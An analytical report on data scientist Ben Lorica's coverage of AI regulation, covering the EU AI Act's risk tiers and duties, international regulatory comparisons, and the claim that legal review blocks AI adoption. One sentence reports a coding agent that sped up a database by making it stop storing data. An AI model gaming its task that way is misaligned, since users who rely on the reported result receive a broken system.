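# Ben Lorica on AI Regulation and the EU AI Act

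## Who is Ben Lorica, and what does a reader need to know about the EU AI Act?

Ben Lorica is a data scientist who writes about machine learning for the people who build it. He publishes Gradient Flow, a newsletter and website on data, machine learning and AI, and hosts The Data Exchange, a podcast of interviews with researchers, founders and engineers. He covers regulation as a side subject, mostly when a law changes what an engineering team has to do. The broadest such law is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

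Lorica came to AI regulation from a technical career. Gradient Flow's *About* page lists him as a former chief data scientist of O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that also ran large industry conferences, several of which he chaired. It also lists a leading role at Databricks, a data and AI software company, and advisory work for startups. According to Gradient Flow's *Disclosure* page of August 2026, he co-chairs the AI Conference and the Agent Conference and is strategic content chair for AI at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. He has also sat on the McKinsey Technology Council and on a generative AI task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. None of these is a legal post; the closest he has held is a past advisory role at Luminos.Law, a law firm that audits AI systems.

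His audience has much the same background. The podcast has had 371 episodes since 2019, and Gradient Flow's *The Data Exchange with Ben Lorica* page lists recent guests such as the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, who discussed why his company built its own model. Recent issues on Gradient Flow's *Newsletter* page cover AI agents used in banks and utilities, and a coding agent that made a database six times faster by changing it so that it no longer stored the data.

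People like that want to know what to build, test and write down, and Lorica reads law with those questions in mind. In summer 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection, opened an investigation of OpenAI. In Gradient Flow's *What We Can Learn from the FTC's OpenAI Probe*, Lorica advised AI teams to prepare their own answers to the agency's questions. The same piece covers New York City's rule on automated hiring tools, and he picks out the details an engineer would need: the annual bias audit, the selection rates to compare across sex and race or ethnicity, the data an auditor may use, and the one-year limit on an audit's validity. He does not ask whether such audits make hiring fairer, or what a rejected candidate could do with the published results. That is a sensible choice for a trade newsletter, but it means the reader sees the law from the side of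 the firms that must comply.

### What he has published on regulation

The list below gives Lorica's main items on the subject in date order. The guest in every interview is Andrew Burt, a lawyer who co-founded Luminos.Law and the software company Luminos.AI.

- 4 June 2020, interview: *Identifying and mitigating liabilities and risks associated with AI*, on why lawyers and technologists need to work together.
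- 27 May 2021, interview: *How Companies Are Investing in AI Risk and Liability Minimization*.
- Summer 2023, his own commentary: the Gradient Flow piece on the FTC and OpenAI.
- 31 August 2023, interview: *Navigating the Risk Landscape*, on generative AI, the FTC investigation and a federal risk framework.
- 28 June 2024, co-written essay: Burt, Schiller and Lorica (2024), in *What is an AI Alignment Platform?*, propose one system for checking a firm's models against law and company values.
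- Mid-2024, interview: *From Preparation to Recovery*, on what to do when an AI system goes wrong.
- Mid-2024, his own commentary: Gradient Flow's *AI Incident Response*, which builds on a conversation with Burt on the same subject.
- 6 February 2025, interview: *Why Legal Hurdles Are the Biggest Barrier to AI Adoption*.
- February 2025 or later, summary of someone else's research: Gradient Flow's *AI Governance Cheat Sheet*, which compares the EU, the US, the UK and China.

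The four kinds of item carry different weight as evidence of what Lorica thinks. The interviews are the easiest to misread. For example, the claim in the title of the February 2025 episode is the guest's, though someone quoting it could easily attribute it to Lorica, the host. Nine days before the episode, Burt (2025) opened *A Data Scientist and a Lawyer Walk Into… Two Different Bars* with the sentence "The biggest barrier to AI adoption is the law." Using the claim as an episode title is some endorsement, though a weak one.

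The introduction to the *Cheat Sheet* credits all the major concepts, comparisons and case studies to a February 2025 paper by Amir Al-Maamari of the University of Passau, which Gradient Flow simplified and rearranged. The *Cheat Sheet*'s description of the EU's requirements as resource-intensive for smaller developers is therefore best read as Al-Maamari's analysis, passed on by Lorica's outlet.

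The "we" in the co-written essay may not always include Lorica. Burt and colleagues write that "we built Luminos.AI", which is true of Burt, and the essay first appeared on that company's website, so it is both an argument and a product pitch. But Lorica put his name to it, and soon afterwards, in *AI Incident Response*, he recommended a unified alignment platform in the first person, so that view can safely be credited to him. The same article is a good model for crediting views, because Lorica marks where Burt's account of incident response ends and his own recommendations begin. He recommends, for example, that companies "go beyond compliance", because in his view meeting the rules does not by itself make a system secure.

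Even the commentary is less independent than it looks. Lorica wrote the FTC piece with help from what he calls "my friends at Luminos.Law", and he recommends the firm's audits in it. Burt or his firm was involved in eight of the nine items above. A view that recurs across them may therefore come from one source, so the repetition should not count as corroboration.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

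The Act is a regulation in the EU's technical sense, so it binds companies directly. A directive would have required each of the 27 member states to pass its own version. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst trace the Act's core to European product-safety law. They stress that, as a result, an AI system counts as a product whose maker must show that it meets certain requirements before selling it. Public authorities then watch the market for products that fail.

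The requirements depend mainly on the use to which someone puts the system. Gradient Flow gives the usual four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. Social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated settings, is the standard example.
- High risk: the system may go on the market only if it meets a long list of requirements. Software that screens job applicants belongs here.
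- Limited risk: the main duty is openness. A chatbot must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds few or no duties. A spam filter is one example in Agiliway's *A Practical Guide to the EU AI Act for Teams and Businesses*, a software vendor's introduction.

The tiers can overlap, so one product can fall under two sets of rules. A high-risk hiring tool that chats with applicants, for example, must also meet the chatbot disclosure requirement.

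A firm that sells software to read CVs and rank applicants for interview would start to find its tier by checking whether the product is an AI system at all. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that learned from past hiring decisions meets this definition, but a filter that only applies rules a person wrote, such as discarding anyone without a driving licence, does not.

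The Act also bans some uses of AI. Software that ranks CVs is lawful but regulated, and adding a feature that reads candidates' emotions from video interviews can move it into the prohibited tier. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety uses, and the European Commission's guidelines apply that ban to recruitment too.

Without that feature, the vendor turns to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. (An annex is as binding as the rest of the law. Kaminski and Selbst explain that EU drafters keep such lists separate so that they are easier to update.) A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. The exemption doesn't cover any listed system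 that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to assess things like their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants on their likely performance profiles them, so the vendor's system is high-risk.

Lorica's early account of the Act needs some correction. The 2023 Gradient Flow piece listed the Act under "Existing Regulations" a year before it entered into force, and described bans on biometric categorisation and predictive policing. The final bans are narrower and cover, for instance, the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinion, and the prediction of crime from profiling alone.

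### Who has to do what

Once a firm knows its tier, it needs to know its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The law firm Pillsbury also lists importers, distributors and manufacturers of products that contain AI, each with its own duties, but most companies will be providers or deployers. The CV vendor is a provider, and a supermarket chain that licenses the software to hire shop staff is a deployer. If the chain had built the tool in-house, it would be both.

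Roles can also change after the sale. The supermarket becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the tool or alters it substantially. It also becomes one if its personnel department uses a general chatbot, which was not high-risk before, to rank applicants. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes that businesses typically try to avoid this shift because of the extra compliance work. Becoming a provider by accident is probably the easiest mistake for Lorica's readers to make, since much of their work is adapting other people's models.

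The provider carries most of the load. For the CV tool, its main duties are roughly these:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the life of the system
- check that training data are relevant and representative, and look for bias in them (ten years of hires by a firm that mostly hired men would be an obvious problem)
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its rankings and overrule them
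- test its accuracy and security, and keep monitoring it after sale.

Before a system can be sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. For hiring tools, the provider does the check itself, without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Lorica described the gist of this in 2023, when he wrote that providers could market systems they believed safe but might face sanctions if the authorities disagreed.

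The value of such a self-check depends on what the provider measures itself against. The Act uses loose terms, such as "representative" data and "appropriate" accuracy, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards written by a joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior of standards, and see it as a threat to both the substance and the legitimacy of the law. The more immediate problem for an engineering team is that the statute alone doesn't specify what score to reach.

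The supermarket, as deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs, watch for problems and tell applicants that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them. According to HCR Law, a British firm, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide group turnover for breaching these general duties, and €35 million or 7% for breaching the bans. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

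The Act gives rejected job applicants little recourse. Kaminski and Selbst observe that it contains no individual right of redress, although concern for fundamental rights was a large part of its stated purpose. An applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and, if the decision has serious effects, ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. To claim damages, the applicant has to use another law, such as discrimination or data protection law.

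### General-purpose models and firms abroad

Many hiring tools now run on a large language model that another company trained. The Act has separate rules for such general-purpose models, which Kaminski and Selbst describe as a later addition that departs from the tiers. These rules apply however the model is used. The model's provider must document it, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office, a new body within the European Commission, has issued a template for that summary. It also organized the drafting of a code of practice for model providers, which the Commission approved on 1 August 2025.

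Providers of the largest models have further duties, because the Act treats these models as a possible source of "systemic risk". As adopted, it presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The CV vendor is still responsible for the hiring system it has built on top of a model, even though the model's developer is responsible for the model itself.

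The Act applies to providers and deployers anywhere in the world if the system goes on the EU market or if people use its output in the EU, as the American law firm Gunderson Dettmer warned its clients in November 2024. A Texan vendor that sells hiring software to a Dutch employer is a provider under the Act even if it has no European office. If the employer instead sends its applications to a recruiter in Texas, who runs the software there and returns a ranked list, the Act still applies because the ranking is used in the EU. The Act does not apply if the same software ranks Texan applicants for a Texan employer.

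## Does Lorica think regulation holds back innovation?

Lorica seems to think that heavy or unclear rules slow companies down, but there is little evidence that he holds this view. His outlet, Gradient Flow, covers the subject mainly in its *AI Governance Cheat Sheet*, which condenses Amir Al-Maamari's paper comparing the EU, the US, the UK and China. Most of the guide follows the paper closely, but one sentence about China departs from it and is the clearest sign of what Gradient Flow itself believes.

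### Four approaches and who pays for them

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares laws, official guidance and academic work from the four places and adds a short case from each. The table gives the comparison as it appears in the paper and the guide. The last column is the least certain because neither source has cost figures.

| | Approach | What it gains | What it gives up | Which firms pay most |
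|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One law with risk tiers and checks before sale | Predictable duties, protection for users | Speed | Small developers without compliance staff |
| US | Federal agencies and states each regulate their own area | Fast launches, specialist regulators | Consistent protection | Firms that operate in several states |
| UK | Existing regulators write guidance for their own sectors | Quick updates, room to experiment | Coverage of systems that fall between regulators | Firms that answer to more than one regulator |
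| China | Central directives that follow state priorities | Rapid rollout | Public transparency, independent oversight | Providers of generative AI and recommendation systems |

Both versions present a trade-off for governments between speed and protection. The paper is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Al-Maamari has no data on start-ups, investment or product launches. His statements about innovation are based on other people's writing and on the four cases. He doesn't name the organisations in those cases, so they are hard to check.

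The German case has a bigger problem, which is that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply when Al-Maamari wrote about it in early 2025. A university hospital adopts software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and he reports that conformity assessments and monitoring under the Act required extra staff and auditing skills. But a hospital that adopts someone else's tool is a deployer, so the conformity assessment would be the manufacturer's job. The hospital may well have spent a lot on compliance, but most of that would have to be due to data protection law, medical device law or early preparation. Gradient Flow repeats the case without mentioning these problems.

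The British and American cases don't fit a simple trade-off between regulation and innovation either. A British start-up used social media and phone data to judge whether people could repay a loan. The financial regulator required risk assessments and continuing audits, and the data protection regulator wanted meaningful disclosure. Their guidance overlapped and sometimes confused the company, but Al-Maamari reports that oversight did not hinder its product launches and that early talks with both regulators helped. In the US, a carmaker tested driverless cars in California, which required proof of safety testing and insurance. Neighbouring states required less. The differences between states made it harder for the company to expand, but the stricter rules did not keep it out of California.

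Lighter rules also leave people outside the firm less protected. The British lender's software risked marking down applicants who leave few digital traces, and Al-Maamari notes that Americans have limited means to contest a credit score or a facial recognition match. Gradient Flow mentions these gaps, but because it is written for developers, it covers what they must do to comply in much more detail.

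### The claim about China

In its section on China, Gradient Flow describes the rules facing Chinese companies as "both less burdensome and more clearly defined" than American or European ones, and says this lets them move faster and potentially take more risks. This claim is Gradient Flow's addition, and presumably Lorica's. It doesn't appear in Al-Maamari's paper, though readers would naturally attribute it to him because the guide credits its comparisons to him. He comes close to the opposite view, grouping China with the EU as the places that impose "more formal regulatory requirements" than the US and the UK.

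The claim also fits badly with the rest of the guide. Just before it, Gradient Flow warns developers that Chinese rules may change quickly, with little notice or public consultation. Elsewhere it says that compliance in China involves registering with the authorities, conducting security assessments and showing that a system matches the government's ethical principles. These rules could still be light in practice, but it is hard to call them clearly defined if they may change with little notice.

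Whether the burden is lighter probably depends on the product. For a chatbot offered to the public, China is stricter than the EU. Under the AI Act, the company's main duty is to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless it also developed the underlying model. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require the chatbot's output to follow the "Core Socialist Values", and Al-Maamari adds that providers have to monitor it in real time. For software that ranks job applicants, the EU may well be stricter, because it attaches its longest list of duties to hiring tools, while the Chinese rules that Al-Maamari describes concentrate on content, data and facial recognition.

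Zhang (2024) gives some support to the "less burdensome" half of the claim, arguing in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese AI rules do a good deal to help the industry. Zhang says the rules have "expressive powers", meaning that a new rule conveys information and helps coordinate the people involved, even if it restricts little. Zhang also finds that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection. If that is right, Chinese firms do have an advantage, and part of it comes from leaving the public less protected.

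Companies have also softened rules before they took effect. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, says some influential technology companies successfully lobbied over policies that were still in draft. After ChatGPT appeared, officials first proposed that all sources of training data should comply with the state's information controls. This would have been very hard to do, because Chinese developers, like others, had built on open models trained partly on websites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which carry material that China censors. The lobbying supports Gradient Flow's view of the burden, but less so for start-ups that have no lawyer to represent them while rules are being drafted.

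The "more clearly defined" half is harder to defend. In *Techno-Federalism*, Wu (2025) finds that local governments in China are pivotal in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. Authority is still more centralised than in the US, where the states lead, but Wu sees both countries moving partway towards a fragmented system. This weakens the contrast with the American "patchwork of state laws" that Gradient Flow singles out. In Al-Maamari's own Chinese case, too, where a city installed facial recognition in public spaces, local agencies differed in how they applied the national data protection laws.

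Chinese policy has also changed a lot over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", when China combined ambitious goals and heavy investment with minimal regulation. Gradient Flow's sentence would have been a fair description of that period, but the content rules came later, in 2023.

Even if Chinese rules were lighter, that wouldn't necessarily explain the speed of Chinese firms. Al-Maamari credits the growth of AI in China to large partnerships between the state and companies, with considerable public funding. Engineering culture may be another cause, judging by the title of a 6 September 2025 episode of Lorica's podcast The Data Exchange, *Why China's Engineering Culture Gives Them an AI Advantage*.

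### Regulating models or regulating uses

In that episode, Lorica and the venture investor Evangelos Simoudis discussed whether governments should oversee foundation models (roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models) or write rules for particular domains. They also discussed intellectual property in training data. The published description lists these subjects but doesn't give either man's position.

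Jérémie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, argued for regulating models in his testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca. People can use a general-purpose model in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow, and Harris compared regulating each use in turn to a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He argued that the most extreme risks come from the model itself, so the law has to apply to the model. He also wanted rules for applications, to deal with other kinds of harm.

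While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, critics warned that rules for foundation models would hurt Europe's own developers. Leicht (2023), in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, replied that a strong focus on these models would benefit the European economy. A small vendor of hiring software, for example, could benefit if the model's developer did the testing. The vendor did not train the language model inside its product, cannot inspect the training data and has no practical way to correct the model's faults. The developer can test once for thousands of customers. If the law leaves all the testing to the vendors, each of them repeats the work with less information.

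One argument for regulating how AI is used is that the same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another. A language model might both summarise meetings and rank job applicants, and only the second task can keep someone from getting a job. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates models built for a specific task from models built without one, and favours rules based on use and impact over rules based on technical specifications. A specification such as the amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to how a product affects people. Another argument is that existing regulators know their fields. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, already classifies medical devices that use AI by the risk to patients.

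Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* objects to any regulation of models themselves, as opposed to how people use them. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The paper's concern is partly political: even if a law starts narrow, what matters is what it becomes over time.

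Another option is to regulate companies. In a separate paper, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for rules that would cover large frontier AI developers based on what kind of organisation they are. Rules for models and uses would remain but matter less. Nearly all of Lorica's readers would fall outside the company-based rules because they build on other companies' models.

Whether to regulate models or their uses seems to depend on the harm. Testing a language model alone can't show whether a vendor's ranking disadvantages women who apply for warehouse jobs. That requires testing the vendor's product with real applications, so a rule about hiring works better. A rule for a business sector is little use against someone who could use a model to help build a weapon, because that person doesn't belong to a regulated sector. The EU regulates both models and uses, which covers more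 harms but gives a company that builds its own model and sells a hiring tool two sets of duties.

### Lorica on American policy

Lorica discussed regulation at least twice in early 2025 with Paco Nathan, the founder of Derwen, a small data and AI consultancy. The full title of The Data Exchange's *Monthly Roundup* (2025), from 23 January, includes "Deregulation", and the full title of The Data Exchange's *The Future of AI* (2025), from 27 February, includes "Regulation". The descriptions add only that the two men talk regularly about AI and technology. The titles show that they were interested in the subject in the first weeks of the second Trump administration, but not whether either man welcomed deregulation.

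His more recent work is mostly about other topics. The four newest issues on Gradient Flow's newsletter page cover AI agents, software verification and robots. Gradient Flow released eleven podcast episodes between 26 March and 28 May 2026, and none of their descriptions mentions AI law. The closest is another conversation with Simoudis, about friction between companies' AI governance committees and employees who adopt tools without approval. It would be guesswork to assign Lorica a view on SB 1047, SB 53 (the narrower law that California passed in 2025), the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 or the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act.

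The remark about the "patchwork of state laws" does touch on one American dispute. Some politicians want Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would override them. Adam Thierer, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, argued that a confusing patchwork of state and local proposals threatens innovation. His best evidence is Colorado, where lawmakers had voted to delay the state's AI law because of its costs and confusing provisions, and Governor Jared Polis asked Congress to preempt laws like it.

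Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* argues that the complaint "rings hollow" because almost every other consumer industry, including carmakers, has learned to deal with local rules. Al-Maamari's driverless car case partly supports each side, since differences between states made expansion harder but didn't stop the tests. Gradient Flow's phrase is closer to Thierer's diagnosis, but it doesn't show that Lorica supports Thierer's remedy, since a firm can dislike fifty sets of rules and still prefer them to one bad federal law.

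### How much of the burden is avoidable?

Some of the cost of complying with the AI Act protects nobody, because it comes from uncertainty about which rules apply. Al-Maamari cites a study in which the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify more than 100 AI systems. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and couldn't clearly place the other 40%. A company in the unclear group has to pay for legal advice, meet all the high-risk duties to be safe, or wait. Clearer guidance with worked examples would reduce that cost without weakening any safeguard. The institute did the study in 2023, on a draft of the Act, so the unclear share may have changed. The final text exempts some narrow tasks, which settles certain cases but also means firms must judge whether an exemption applies.

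Other costs come from paperwork and expertise. Al-Maamari mentions extra staff, auditing skills and the trouble that smaller firms have with complex requirements to explain their systems. Much of this cost is fixed, so a start-up with five customers has to write roughly the same technical file for a hiring tool as a company with five thousand. Standard templates would help, as would letting one set of documents serve both the AI Act and data protection law where the two overlap. Regulators can also offer sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision before a full launch. But some of the work can't be cut without reducing protection for job applicants, such as checking whether a hiring tool's training data favour men.

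Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, two American legal scholars, made a different reply in 2026. They expect AI to make compliance much cheaper by doing many compliance tasks with little human help. The trade-off would then become less severe as the technology improves. They suggest that lawmakers could pass some rules now that would take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. Cheaper compliance would also address part of the worry about small firms, which could buy help that only large companies can afford today.

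The argument is plausible for much of the work. An AI agent could draft the technical file for a hiring tool, calculate selection rates for men and women, search the logs for faults and watch for changes in the law. But it could not decide how large a gap in those rates is acceptable, because that decision belongs to people who can be held accountable for it. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an employer can't delegate that oversight to another machine. And if documents become almost free to produce, regulators will receive more of them and will need their own tools to check which are true.

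Lorica has backed a related idea since 2024, when he helped propose the AI alignment platform. So he presumably thinks better tools can remove at least part of the delay.

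## Why does Lorica's coverage treat legal review as an obstacle to using AI?

Lorica's coverage treats legal review as an obstacle mainly because his regular guest on the subject, the lawyer Andrew Burt, sees it as one. Burt argues that AI projects stall inside companies while data scientists wait for lawyers to approve their models. He also runs a company that sells software to shorten the wait. Such delays are probably a real problem in large firms with many models, but surveys only partly support his claim that law is the biggest barrier to adoption.

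### From legal expertise to legal hurdles

Judging by the titles and short descriptions of the five interviews, the emphasis moved from what lawyers can contribute to how much legal review slows companies down. When Lorica first interviewed Burt in June 2020, Burt was chief legal officer of Immuta, a data governance company, and had co-founded BNH.ai, a law firm run by lawyers and technologists. They discussed why a law firm was the right kind of organization to manage AI risk, and the legal profession's long experience of managing risk in other fields. They also covered model governance, the rules and records a company uses to control how its staff build, approve and change models.

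The May 2021 episode covered companies' investments in reducing risk and liability. By August 2023, ChatGPT had changed the topics of discussion, and Lorica asked Burt, whose firm was now called Luminos.Law, about generative AI, the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is a voluntary guide to identifying, documenting and managing risks. Burt helped write it, according to *AI Governance at Scale*, a 2026 Red Clover Advisors podcast interview with him.

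In July 2024 they turned to what a company should do when an AI system goes wrong. *For When Artificial Intelligence Goes Awry*, published by GARP, an association of risk managers, presents Burt's case for a separate plan. He says cybersecurity plans are designed for outside attacks, but an AI system can do harm without being attacked. If a hiring tool starts marking down women, for example, the company has to respond even though nobody hacked the tool.

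The February 2025 episode was the first with legal hurdles in its title. As a guest in 2020, Burt had explained why a law firm was the right form for his business, but Lorica now introduced him as chief executive of Luminos.AI, a software start-up whose tools help legal teams sign off on AI risks. A month earlier, ZwillGen, another law firm, had bought Luminos.Law. ZwillGen's *Andrew Burt* describes Luminos.Law as now being ZwillGen's AI division.

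### How approval stalls

Burt set out the argument in his January 2025 article. He doesn't claim that the laws are too strict. His complaint is that data scientists have tools for measuring performance, lawyers have different tools for assessments and paperwork, and neither group can see what the other is doing. (By "lawyers" he means anyone who approves models for risk, including privacy officers and compliance staff.) Burt gives an example of how a request for approval usually goes:

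- Day 1: A data scientist asks whether a model can be deployed. The lawyer asks for a written description.
- Day 7: The data scientist sends one, after gathering details from colleagues, the business unit, code repositories and a project tracker.
- Day 14: The lawyer asks who reviewed the training data and whether anyone tested the model for bias.
- Day 21: The data scientist replies that the privacy office approved the data but nobody tested for bias, and asks which tests to use. The lawyer has to find out.

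After that, the lawyer consults other lawyers, the data scientist's team finds or writes the testing code, and the two sides discuss what to do about any bias they find. Burt says the whole process typically takes three to six months.

A firm with one model might tolerate this, but the delays grow with the number of models. Suppose a legal team can review five models at a time and each review takes four months. It can approve 15 models a year, so a company with 40 models would wait more than two and a half years for the last one. Burt thinks companies in this position either skip proper review and deploy risky systems, or wait and lose much of the benefit of using AI. He doesn't estimate the financial cost.

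His example convincingly shows bad organisation, but it doesn't show that law is the barrier. The data scientist spends two of the first three weeks learning about a model that their own team built. Better records would save most of that time without any change in the law. The lawyer's questions also reveal that nobody had tested for bias, and finding that out would be worth the three weeks if the model ranked job applicants.

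### The alignment platform

Seven months before that article, Burt, Mike Schiller and Lorica proposed a solution in their essay on AI alignment platforms. They argue that companies have plenty of AI tools but none that covers all the legal and ethical risks of a model. The chief privacy officer handles privacy, the information security team handles security, and lawyers usually handle bias and copyright. Some tools work only for predictive models, such as one that scores job applicants, and others only for generative models, such as a chatbot, so a company that uses both has to piece together its own system.

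The authors propose a single platform with three layers:

- Workflow management gives each team its tasks, records what it has done and sends each model to either manual or automated review.
- Analysis and validation measures risks such as bias, toxic output and the use of sensitive data, both before launch and while the model is in use.
- Reporting keeps a log of every test and fix, and summarises them in plain English.

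For software that ranks CVs, the layers would work together roughly like this. The product team proposes the tool, and the workflow layer assigns tasks to the data science, privacy and legal teams. Because the tool affects people's jobs, the company would probably choose manual review. The analysis layer runs a bias test agreed in advance, such as comparing how often the tool selects men and women, so the teams don't spend weeks choosing one. If the test shows bias against women, the developers change the model and test it again. The authors accept that harm rarely falls to zero, so the reviewers must then decide whether the tool is useful enough to justify the remaining harm. The lawyer uses the full record to approve or reject the tool. If the company launches it, the tests continue, because both the model's output and the legal standards can change.

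Generative models produce too much text for people to check, so Luminos.AI uses other AI models to score every output. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on a prototype called Judicial AI, which draws up a "constitution" of legal standards and uses it to train an AI judge. This would make checking much faster, but someone still has to check the judge, because if it misapplies discrimination law, it could approve the same mistake in every system it monitors.

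The essay uses "alignment" to mean that a model fits the law, regulations and the company's values, and it expressly excludes artificial general intelligence and the values of society at large. AI safety researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. A system can meet one definition but not the other. A hiring tool that reliably rejects older applicants, as its designer intended, is aligned in the researchers' sense but probably illegal. A tool that was meant to find good workers but learned to favour long CVs is misaligned in that sense, though it may break no law. Readers could easily confuse the two meanings, because the issue of Gradient Flow that carried the essay also listed four principles from the research field: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality.

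The proposal is sensible, particularly the idea of agreeing on tests in advance. But the authors go too far when they call a platform "the only way" to achieve this kind of alignment. They report that customers typically wait two to six months for approval, and some more than a year, but give no figures for how long approval takes with the platform. They also don't compare the platform with cheaper changes, such as a shared checklist or one person with the power to decide.

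Burt himself has since recommended that companies put one or two senior leaders in charge and give them a budget and the authority to act. Software can't do this for them. In the 2026 interview, he says many companies have AI governance committees with too many members and too little authority. One potential customer told him that 15 people would have to sign off before the company could use Luminos.AI.

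### Who benefits from the argument

Luminos.AI has an interest in persuading companies that legal review is slow and that software can fix it. According to IAPP, Burt and his colleagues set it up as a separate company because law firms can't accept outside capital, and it raised $1.7 million in its first funding round. Its marketing still made this case in December 2025, when *The AI Governance Opportunity*, by the Luminos AI Team, called AI governance "a huge bottleneck" and told readers that every AI project at their company now had to go through the legal team.

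In a 2026 interview with Red Clover Advisors, Burt said that people he spoke to once had six months' notice before their company used its first generative AI system. Some now have three weeks, or find that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are already in use. He worries that companies are adopting AI too fast, and thinks many won't take the risks seriously until there are major failures and fines. This fits his earlier warning that companies would skip reviews that took too long. But legal review isn't much of a barrier where companies deploy agents before their lawyers hear about them.

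Burt may be right despite his commercial interest, and his work has given him a close view of how companies approve models. But companies probably come to him because they are struggling with approvals, so his estimate of three to six months may be accurate for them and still be a poor guide to companies in general.

Gradient Flow discloses that Lorica used to advise Luminos.Law but gives no dates. That role is not evidence that he has a financial interest in the software company. His biography below Gradient Flow's copy of the essay mentions his conferences and podcast but not the advisory role, though a note there names Luminos.AI as the original publisher.

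### What firms say stops them

In the essay, Burt and colleagues refer to "survey after survey" in which executives name risk as a main barrier to AI, but they don't identify any. The best independent check on this claim is the EU's annual survey of technology use in businesses, which covers firms with at least ten staff. In the 2021 round, national statistical offices surveyed 148,000 of the EU's 1.5 million such firms, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

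The survey asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it for their reasons, and they can give more than one. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports these results for the EU:

| Reason for not using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
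| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% |

Lack of expertise is the most common reason by a wide margin, so Burt's claim is wrong if taken literally. It is more plausible if we count the two legal reasons together. The published figures don't show how many firms gave both, so the share with some legal worry could range from about 54%, if the overlap is nearly complete, to well above the 70% that lack expertise, if it is small. Law is clearly a major concern for firms that have considered AI but not adopted it, and it may be the largest.

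But these firms made up only 11.1% of all firms in the survey's scope in 2025, so those that cited unclear legal consequences were only about 6% of the total. Euronews (2026), citing EUTechLoop's analysis of the same survey, gives somewhat higher shares of all firms, 7.5% for legal uncertainty and 8% for data protection, but also ranks lack of expertise first. About 20% of firms already used AI, which leaves roughly seven in ten that neither used it nor had considered it. Those firms were not asked why. Some may have decided against considering AI because they heard that the law was difficult, but most had probably never reached the point of facing a legal question.

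Differences between countries also suggest that law is not the main explanation. The AI Act applies throughout the EU, but 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), while the AI Council at BCCI puts the Romanian figure at 5%. National regulators may apply the same rules differently, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

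Adoption rates by company size also suggest that legal review is not the biggest barrier. In the EU, 55% of firms with at least 250 staff use AI, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49. Large firms are the most likely to have a legal department that reviews models, so if review were the biggest barrier, they might be expected to use AI less. However, their greater wealth and technical skill could outweigh the delay.

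The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reaches a similar conclusion about Europe's gap with the United States. It accepts that regulation has had some effect but attributes more of the gap to scarce skills and capital. On capital, it cites the fact that American firms received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture funding in 2025. Venture funding reflects who builds AI more than who uses it, so the skills argument is stronger.

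None of these figures measures the delay that Burt describes. A firm needs clearer guidance if it can't tell what the law requires, but a better process if its lawyers take four months to answer an email chain. A firm with no technical staff has neither problem yet, because it has no model to submit. Burt's account fits companies that already have data scientists, lawyers and a queue of models, and the survey leaves out finance, which has many such companies.

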